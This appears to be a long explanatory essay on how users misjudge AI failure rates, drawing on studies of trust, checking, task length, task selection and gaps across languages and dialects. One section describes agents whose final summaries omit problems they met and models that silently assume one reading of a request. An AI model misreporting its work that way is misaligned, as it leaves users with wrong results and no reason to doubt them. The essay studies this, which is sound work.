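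In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When the researchers offered no money for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with it. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Since people with AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, some must have given up their own correct answer for the model's wrong one.

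Paying people ten cents for each right answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one helped a little. In one experiment, it raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%, and they consulted the model less. But they still declined only 2% of questions, while people without AI declined 21%. In another experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. With no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

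Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions to make the AI fail, so these numbers don't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use. People may also defer more or less to a model that is usually right. The rise in confidence affects whether users notice failures more than the fall in accuracy does. A person who feels unsure has a reason to look something up, and a wrong answer from the AI can remove that reason by making them feel sure.

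### Who checks, and what a check catches

People vary widely in how often they check a chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues put a web-search button beside their chatbot and used a browser extension to record which pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants were not detectably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so it may partly reflect how the task went.

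Two people with the same failure rate can therefore notice very different numbers of failures. Suppose two users each make 200 requests, and ten of each user's requests fail. If one user checks every answer and catches 80% of failures, while the other never checks and catches 10%, the first will notice about eight failures and the second about one. Each may think the other careless or unlucky. The second user also has little reason to start checking, because little seems to go wrong.

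Users who check an answer may still miss the error. In the same experiment, people who consulted other AI tools were somewhat more accurate, but people who visited more ordinary websites were not. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict or only partly fit, so a quick search could easily lead to the same mistake as the chatbot's. A search would probably catch more errors on simpler questions. When the chatbot was wrong, people who said they knew the subject well were less likely to find the right answer.

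Some people use tools that make checking easier. In the Penn State experiment that McVerry describes, nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to click a verification button did so. Trust in the chatbot fell only among those who clicked; a small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower it. Clicking once to check a single answer takes much less effort than searching to check every answer in a working day, so the experiment probably overstates how often people would check in ordinary use.

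People also seem to check less when the result looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. In about 12% of them Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations gave more instructions. The share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations, and the share who specified a format was 14.5 points higher. But they evaluated the results less:

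| Behaviour in the conversation | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 percentage points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 percentage points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 percentage points |

A polished appearance may explain the difference, but Anthropic offers two other explanations. Factual precision may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of a web page, and users may test the result outside the conversation, where Anthropic can't see it. Outside testing is especially plausible for code. In the later interviews, 51% of participants said they checked Claude's work against something external, such as a source document, a test or another person. A dataset of conversations would miss most of these checks.

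The interviews also produced 18 substantial accounts of errors that people had at first missed. Half of the people who gave these accounts had since changed how they work, for example by making Claude quote its source before giving advice. The accounts can't show how many errors people miss, because they include only errors that somebody eventually found.

Careful users also reject correct answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer when it was right. Steyvers and colleagues found that when people overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

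Such false alarms partly make up for missed failures in a user's count, but they don't make the count a better guide to when the system goes wrong. If the user in the running example notices two of the ten failures and wrongly rejects four good answers, they count six failures, of which only two are real.

### Failures the system does not report

Users increasingly hand whole tasks to AI agents, which work through many steps. Few people read every step. Most read the agent's summary at the end, and if it leaves out a problem, they may have no other sign of it. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up sales from four spreadsheets and one file is missing. If the agent totals the other three and mentions the missing file, the job is unfinished, but the user knows what to do next. If it gives the same total without mentioning the missing file, the user has a wrong figure and no obvious reason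 to doubt it. A newer model could fail less often than its predecessor and still leave users with more failures they don't notice, if it reported fewer of the problems it met.

When a request in an ordinary chat is ambiguous, a model may also pick one reading and answer without mentioning the choice. In the rerun by Potts and Sudhof, the AI annotators flagged a silent assumption in 15.8% of the original answers and 10.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages are rough, because the two main annotators agreed on this label only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.20). A user could spot such an assumption by comparing the answer with what they meant, but only if the difference shows in the result. For example, a table of average incomes looks the same whether the model used the mean or the median.

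### Why software work exposes more failures

Potts and Sudhof found that, of the ten most common subjects in their sample, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. They suggest that programmers can verify the results, often have the expertise to spot mistakes, and readily tell the system when it makes one. The association is weaker in the raw counts than in the statistic they use, which can exaggerate small differences.

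Failures in code are easier to notice in all three ways. A programmer can often see what is wrong by reading the code. Checking it takes little effort because the same tests can run again after every change, and tests were the usual way to check code in Anthropic's interviews. The consequences also come quickly. A program that calls a function that doesn't exist stops with an error message, usually naming the line, whereas a user who believes a false statement about a historical event gets no such message and may repeat it for years.

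Users can even misjudge which tasks a system is worse at if they notice failures more often on some tasks than on others. If a system fails on 15% of factual questions and a user notices 20% of those failures, the user sees it fail on 3% of factual questions. If it fails on 5% of coding requests and the user notices 80% of those failures, the user sees it fail on 4% of coding requests. The system then seems slightly worse at coding, although it fails three times as often on factual questions.

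The advantage is smaller for people who can't program, since they can see that an app opens but not whether it stores passwords safely. Even professionals get quick feedback only on the faults that their tests or users trigger. A program that rounds a price wrongly once in 10,000 sales can run for months before anyone complains, and by then several people and more than one AI system may have changed the code.

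## How failure rates vary by task and how users select their tasks

Even a user who catches every failure learns only about the tasks they give the system. Users don't choose those tasks at random, and AI systems fail at some tasks many times as often as at others.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

Longer tasks usually fail more often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is the time a skilled human needs, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, timed human experts on a set of tasks and recorded how often models completed the same tasks.

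METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

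Two users of such a model can still have very different experiences. Suppose its horizon is 27 hours and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long, which makes β about 0.86. The 80% figure is invented.

| Time the task takes a human | Failure rate | Expected failures in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.2% | 2 |
| 1 hour | 5.5% | 11 |
| 8 hours | 26% | 52 |
| 27 hours | 50% | 100 |

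Someone who gives the model only ten-minute tasks would correctly conclude that it is dependable for those tasks, while a colleague who gives it day-long tasks would see one in four fail.

The numbers for short tasks are the least certain, because they depend on the shape of the curve far from the horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that shape. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. A user who moves from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks should therefore see much less change than one who moves from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both increases are tenfold.

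The length of the horizons is also less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

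Most users need an AI system to succeed far more often than half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't publish a time horizon for 99% success because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Testers therefore have the same trouble as users in estimating how often rare failures occur.

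### What length leaves out

Tasks that take a human the same amount of time can have very different failure rates when an AI does them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats one such task every week may therefore see only successes or only failures.

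METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a computer can score. The human completion times come from people new to the task, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

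The newest models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

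### Success rates in actual use

Companies have begun to publish success rates for real work, and these also fall as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers delegated to AI agents.

| Time the task would take a human | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

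The improvement may be partly due to task selection. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate while the models improved.

These rates also count any task that needed help as a failure, which is a stricter standard than many users would apply. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes earlier OpenAI figures in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who doesn't mind stepping in would count far fewer failures.

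In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. He defines the horizon as the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's delegated tasks, 33 times shorter than the same models' general benchmark scores would predict. The predicted horizon is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the true gap is several times smaller, a user who relied on the benchmark horizon would expect far too much.

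In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess whether it had succeeded at the tasks in anonymised transcripts of its use from November 2025. By this measure Claude usually succeeded, but less often on tasks that would take a human longer. The success rate was 66% on tasks that require a college education, according to a summary of the report, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026).

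Appel and colleagues also found over 3,000 different work tasks in conversations with Claude. The ten most common made up 24% of the sample, and the most common, fixing errors in software, made up 6%. Any single user tries only a small fraction of these tasks.

The Claude success rates have two weaknesses. Claude graded its own work, and the transcripts include only tasks that people chose to bring to it. Anyone who had already given up on using Claude for a task contributed nothing to that task's success rate.

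### How one early failure can end the evidence

Users who wrongly stop using AI for a task never see the successes that would have corrected them. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People who repeat what worked and avoid what didn't can look risk-averse even if they don't dislike risk.

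Suppose that an AI system succeeds at a type of task 80% of the time. Everyone tries it once. The 20% whose first try fails give up, and the others make nine more tries. Those who gave up have seen a success rate of zero. Those who continued have had one success and can expect 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 more, which makes 8.2 out of ten, or 82%. The average of the success rates that users have seen is

$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times \frac{1 + 9 \times 0.8}{10} = 0.656$$

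The average user has thus seen about 66% success from a system that succeeds 80% of the time. Small samples alone wouldn't cause this, because if everyone tried the system ten times regardless of the results, the average would be 80%.

The error remains even if the people who stay keep using the system. Their own average falls from 82% towards 80% as further tries dilute their early good luck, but the average for those who quit stays at zero. With a success rate of *s*, the average across all users approaches *s*² as the people who stay make more tries. That limit is 64% in this case, and 25% for a task that succeeds half the time.

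The company that runs the system would record a success rate of exactly 80%, since each user makes 8.2 tries on average, of which 6.56 succeed. People who quit make few requests, so they have little effect on this figure. A survey that asked each user for a success rate would give everyone equal weight and arrive at 66%. Both figures would be accurate, the first as an average over requests and the second as an average over users.

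Most of the error would disappear if users gave up only when their first two tries both failed. Only 4% would then quit, and the average would be 77%. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to people who try an option less often after it disappoints them, instead of quitting completely. If users whose first try failed made one more try instead of nine, the average would be about 74%.

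These calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success, but the GPT-5 results show that this can be wrong. Suppose that a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and a third succeed half the time. After one failure, the chance that the task is one that always fails is two in three, and the chance that another try will succeed is only one in six. It is then quite reasonable to give up on that task, but it is a mistake to give up on everything that resembles it, such as all spreadsheets because one had a confusing layout.

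A sensible decision to stop delegating a type of task can become outdated. An OpenAI researcher who stopped delegating three-hour tasks in March, when 23% succeeded, would not have experienced the rise to 46% by October.

### When dropping tasks makes a system look better

Giving up on a task makes a user too pessimistic about that task, but it can make the same user too optimistic about the system as a whole. Suppose someone divides their requests equally between two types of task, one that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. Their overall success rate is

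$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775$$

or 77.5%. If they then drop the weaker type and send only the other, they experience 95%. In 200 requests, their expected number of failures falls from 45 to 10. The system hasn't changed at all, but the user might well think that it has improved.

The 95% success rate is accurate for the requests the user now sends, but not for the original mix. A partial shift toward the type of task the system handles better has a smaller effect. If that type made up 80% of the user's requests instead of all of them, the success rate would be 88%.

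This is a form of survivorship bias, a selection bias in which successes stay in view and failures drop out of view. It can occur even if the user forgets nothing, because once they have spent a year sending only the tasks that work, failures on the other type are a small and old part of their record.

Selection can also make an improving system look worse, because people who come to trust a system give it harder work. Suppose a user sends 90% easy tasks, with a success rate of 98%, and 10% hard ones, with a success rate of 50%. The overall failure rate is about 7%. A new model then raises the success rates to 99% and 70%, and the user, impressed, starts sending equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The overall failure rate rises to about 16%, although the new model is better at both.

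Experienced users seem to bring harder tasks. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report on the use of Claude that they attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. According to The Decoder, they used Claude for work more often, while newcomers tended to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food. Experienced users still had a success rate about four percentage points higher after adjustment for task type, model, purpose and country.

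Anthropic attributes the difference to habits and strategies that people learn with practice. But survivorship bias could explain some of it. As PPC Land notes, the experienced group had used Claude for at least six months. If people who got poor results were more likely to quit before then, the remaining users would have a higher success rate even if nobody had learned anything. Adjusting for the type of task can't remove this effect, because two people can do the same type of task and still have different failure rates.

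### What happened when METR tried to measure developers

METR encountered this kind of selection when it studied how AI affects programmers' speed. In early 2025, it had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they already knew. The developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

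The size of the slowdown doesn't show how often the AI failed. A developer can lose time with an assistant that makes no mistakes, for instance by waiting for its answers, or save time with one that often fails if the failures are easy to spot. But the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is relevant to how well people judge reliability. These were experts judging their own work on familiar code, and they were wrong even about whether the AI sped them up or slowed them down. There is no obvious reason to expect people who judge a system's failure rate from memory to do better.

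In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported these estimates beside the earlier one:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original developers, second study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
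| 47 new developers, second study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, therefore warns against reading the 18% to mean that AI now makes developers 18% more productive.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join for this reason, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

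Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five. The average saving is 27.5%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining six is 12.5%. METR could assign those six tasks at random and still get an estimate that is less than half the true average.

METR therefore thinks that its new estimates probably understate how much AI speeds these developers up, though it is harder to say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. The overall estimate is 20% when values are deliberately chosen to favour AI, but this figure is meant to explore the possible bias and is not a best guess.

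Selection also affected the first study. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore make AI look less helpful than it was across the developers' full workload. That could explain part of the gap between what they felt and what METR measured, but the developers also misjudged how AI affected their speed on the tasks in the study itself.

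The developers withheld from METR the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and they were free to do those tasks with AI outside the study. METR's sample therefore included too few of AI's best cases. The same choices would have the opposite effect on the developers' everyday impressions, because someone who uses AI mainly where it works well rarely sees it at its worst.

Giving everyone the same task prevents them from selecting their own, so they can't withhold a task or switch to an easier one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot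 covered only one task, and the advantage could be larger or smaller on others.

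## How failure rates vary by language, dialect and country

Two people can give an AI system the same task and face different chances of failure because one writes in English and the other in Hindi, or because they speak different varieties of English. Measured gaps range from almost nothing on easy questions to a doubled error rate in some speech recognition systems.

### Why scarce training text causes failures

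A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, so it learns most about what appears there most often. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on how models handle rarer facts. A rare fact adjusts the model only a few times during training, and more common material can overwrite those adjustments. When someone asks about that fact, the model may give a generic answer that sounds likely, such as describing a particular person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant.

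Models process text in pieces called tokens, which adds to the problem. Developers choose the tokens so that typical training text needs as few as possible. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a language with little text online may break into many fragments that mean little on their own. Later training can also teach a model to hedge on obscure questions, even when it has learned the answer.

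Training data is also scarce for dialects. African American English, a variety with its own regular grammar and pronunciation, makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open training collections, according to research cited in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026). Common quality filters also remove it more often than mainstream American English.

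Models are also more accurate about some places than others. Badhe and colleagues describe a test called CPopQA, in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did substantially worse on important events in regions with less online presence, including Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Models that do well on standard bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures. Web search should reduce such errors by supplying facts the model never learned, but only if they have been published online.

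### Gaps between languages

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026), the most detailed recent comparison of languages, translates a set of English tasks for AI agents into ten languages. The tasks take place in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. All seven models did worse outside English. The table shows, for five of them, the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

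| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Claude's nine-point gap means that it failed on 26% of tasks instead of 17%, or about 50% more often. The gap was larger on single attempts, at 14 points, and larger still when all three attempts had to succeed, at 17.5 points. Claude could still do most of the tasks in other languages, but less consistently.

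The test itself caused some of these failures. The researchers translated the tasks by machine, which made some of them impossible, and used an AI system to grade part of the results. An automated review of Claude's failures attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the grading. Five people rechecked 140 of these failures and agreed with the review on 91% of them. On single attempts, Claude's own errors probably account for about eight points of the 14-point gap.

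The extra failures came mainly from taking the wrong number of actions and poor final replies, not from worse handling of numbers. Linguists who read the records found that missing grammatical cues led to the most serious unwanted actions. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian don't mark articles and plurals as English does, so a translated request may not show whether the user means one email or several. An English speaker could use the same agent for years without sending it a request with this ambiguity.

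Caciolai and colleagues compared four sizes of an earlier Qwen model. The larger ones all did better overall, but the gap between English and the other languages was wider for the largest model (12.7 points) than for the smallest (8.1 points).

More recent models still show gaps, although their size varies widely. In *LoWAgent* (2026), which tests agents that use websites, GPT-6 Luna's performance dropped by 15.6% in Urdu and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 16.6% in Amharic, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost only 1.5 to 7.3 points across four languages. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on one task fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in languages with little online text, but its summarising score hardly fell. The scores of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell much further.

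Difficulty explains some of this variation. *XLGoBench* (2026) gave models step-by-step computing tasks of increasing complexity. Models scored near 100% in every language on the simplest tasks, and gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity, with the largest in Tamil and Telugu. In *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of just 0.4 points on school mathematics problems, where its average accuracy of 99.3% left little room for one. The very small Gemma 3 1B had a gap of 24.7 points on the same problems.

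Translation has improved for languages that models used to handle badly. *M-GATE* (2026) compared older and newer models and found that the average translation score for languages with little online text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, with the best recent models reaching about 0.74. For well-represented languages, the average rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap between the two averages shrank from 0.49 to 0.34, partly because scores for well-represented languages were already near the top of the scale.

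People who mix languages may also get an accurate answer in the language they read less well. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models with simulated bilingual users. The models mostly replied in the main language of the latest message, even when earlier messages showed that the user struggled with it. But when 25 real bilingual speakers chose suitable replies, only 71% of their choices met the researchers' standard, so real users would have accepted some of the replies counted as failures.

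### News answers in different countries

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers in 14 languages. Of the 2,709 answers to a shared set of questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, such as a factual error or a missing source.

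The rates varied widely between broadcasters:

| Significant problem | Overall | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Sources | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Too little context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

Each broadcaster rated only about 120 of these answers in each language. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, a sample of that size would usually give a figure between 36% and 54%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain extremes as far apart as 26% and 67%.

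The full report by the EBU and BBC warns that the study was not designed to compare languages or countries, so these results don't show that the assistants were worse in some than in others. Some journalists may have rated more strictly than others, despite efforts to agree on standards. The assistants were also asked to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, so a broadcaster whose website was hard for them to read could have received worse answers for that reason alone.

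The EBU (2025) said in its press release that the problem was not tied to language, market or assistant. The rates differ, but even the lowest was 26%, so the statement is compatible with the table if it means that serious problems occurred everywhere.

Answers to questions in English were significantly more likely to include at least one link to a source, a difference that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. English speakers could therefore check answers more easily, so a user's language may affect how many failures they notice as well as how many they receive.

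The EBU and BBC also give an example in which the answer seemed to change with the country. When asked in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told the Canadian broadcaster that the main targets were Canada and Mexico. Perplexity, asked the same question in Dutch for a Belgian broadcaster, named the European Union. Because these were different assistants, we can't tell whether language or location caused the difference.

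### Varieties of English

Dialects allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can change a question's grammar without changing its meaning. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite test questions in six varieties of English. The questions came from three standard tests: BoolQ (yes/no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects). The table shows how accuracy in each variety differed from accuracy in standard American English for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of their three models.

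| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American (accuracy) | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% |
| Chicano | −0.5 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| Appalachian | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Southern | −1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| African American | −1.9 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Indian | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Singaporean | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

Most of these losses in accuracy are small, but they raise the failure rate by a larger proportion. On BoolQ, the failure rate rises from 12.3% in standard American English to 15.4% in Singaporean English, or from about 25 wrong answers in 200 questions to about 31.

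The large MMLU loss for Chicano English is probably misleading. The software could alter only 6,772 questions for that variety, compared with 11,672 in the standard set, and those questions may have been harder. When Pan and colleagues looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English had the smallest MMLU loss, at 4.8%, and Singaporean English had the largest, at 11.2%.

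But this second measure exaggerates the harm because it counts right answers that became wrong but not wrong answers that became right. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, lost 21.6% of its correct MMLU answers when the questions were in Singaporean English. Yet its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. The headline drop of up to 20% comes from this measure, so it doesn't mean that a user's failure rate rises by 20 points.

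A few grammar rules caused much of the loss in accuracy. Three had especially large effects: using "it" where standard English has "there" ("it's a problem with the car"), leaving out a form of "be" ("she a doctor"), and using "y'all". In questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the dialect's total loss. Moving a phrase to the front of the sentence lowered accuracy in all three models, while leaving out "the" rarely did. Someone whose dialect differs from standard English mainly in harmless ways may therefore see no gap.

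Software can't reproduce everything about how people write, and Pan and colleagues note that other researchers found larger losses with African American English written by people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) is therefore valuable because it tested real speakers, though with an older model, GPT-4o. People in four countries chatted with an agent running on that model to complete customer-service tasks, such as returning an order.

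In the United States, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American English. Race and dialect were paired in recruitment, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects. Some tasks may also have failed because a participant left out part of the instructions.

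Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded on 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, compared with 49.2% for American speakers of standard English. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 40 participants per group and four tasks each, the study could easily have missed a real gap of a few points.

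Developers often test agents with simulated users, which are AI models that play the customer. This study shows how such tests can hide a gap between dialects. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent succeeded with simulated users 50% of the time on average. That figure was almost exactly right for speakers of standard American English but about 11 percentage points too high for speakers of African American English. The simulation was less accurate for individual levels of difficulty, but a developer who looked only at the average would have found nothing wrong.

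Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) observe in *DiaLLM* that models increasingly understand dialects but still write standard English that leans American. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman and Demeester (2026) had three model configurations continue real conversations between speakers, and all three used less of the dialect than the speakers had. This may not matter to someone who wants a factual answer, but it can make the result useless to someone who wants dialogue for a story set in their own community.

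### Speech recognition

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched recordings. Mojarad and Tang report that the word error rate was roughly twice as high for speakers of African American English. The gap was just as large when speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had trouble with pronunciation rather than vocabulary.

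*Connecting the Dots* (2026) compares 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The systems were consistently good on mainstream American English, but the gap between it and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. Some newer systems were much worse than their predecessors on a particular accent, in one case by 65 percentage points. An update could therefore improve a product for most customers while making it nearly unusable for others.

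Mojarad and Tang looked for the causes of speech recognition errors in 10,036 recorded utterances from 223 speakers of African American English. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly affected that word. When the two occurred together, their effects added up, but neither detectably worsened the other. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the effects of these two features did not consistently shrink.

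People can see at once that a transcript is wrong, and some then change how they speak so the system will understand them. This lowers their failure rate, but only through extra work that other users never have to do.

### Less fluent prompts

People who write in English as a second language may get worse answers even when their meaning is clear. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built the FABLE dataset to find out which features of less fluent English matter. They started with Chinese prompts that real users had sent to chatbots for writing tasks, such as drafting emails or stories. A model then translated each prompt into English several times, at set skill levels from one to four in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation.

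FABLE contains 190,911 English prompts, such as one at the lowest level that begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The researchers tested 34 open-weight models on a random 5,000 of these prompts, and another AI model rated the overall quality of each answer from one to five. They gave this judge a clean translation of the request so that it could assess whether the answer met the user's actual need.

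Prompts with weak content, organisation and vocabulary led to answers that were weaker in the same respects, although the models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes. Someone who asks in vague, disorganised English for help with a formal letter may get back a vague, disorganised letter with perfect spelling. This could be hard for the user to notice, because judging the letter takes the same skills as writing it.

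Overall quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-point improvement in an area of fluency. The researchers estimated this effect for four of the areas, leaving out organisation because it overlapped too much with the others. A prompt that is one point better in all four should therefore get an answer 0.26 to 0.46 points better, which is more than the gain of about 0.21 points from a model ten times larger.

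Content and mechanics had the largest effects. Bad spelling can therefore make an answer worse even though the mistakes don't reappear in it, perhaps because the request is harder to understand. The content effect is less clearly about language, because a prompt with weak content may give the model less to work with, as a vague request from a native speaker would. When the researchers compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers.

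Several features of the study limit what it can say about a real user's failure rate:

- Other models wrote the less fluent English, and people who rated 100 of the translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning.
- The AI judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings.
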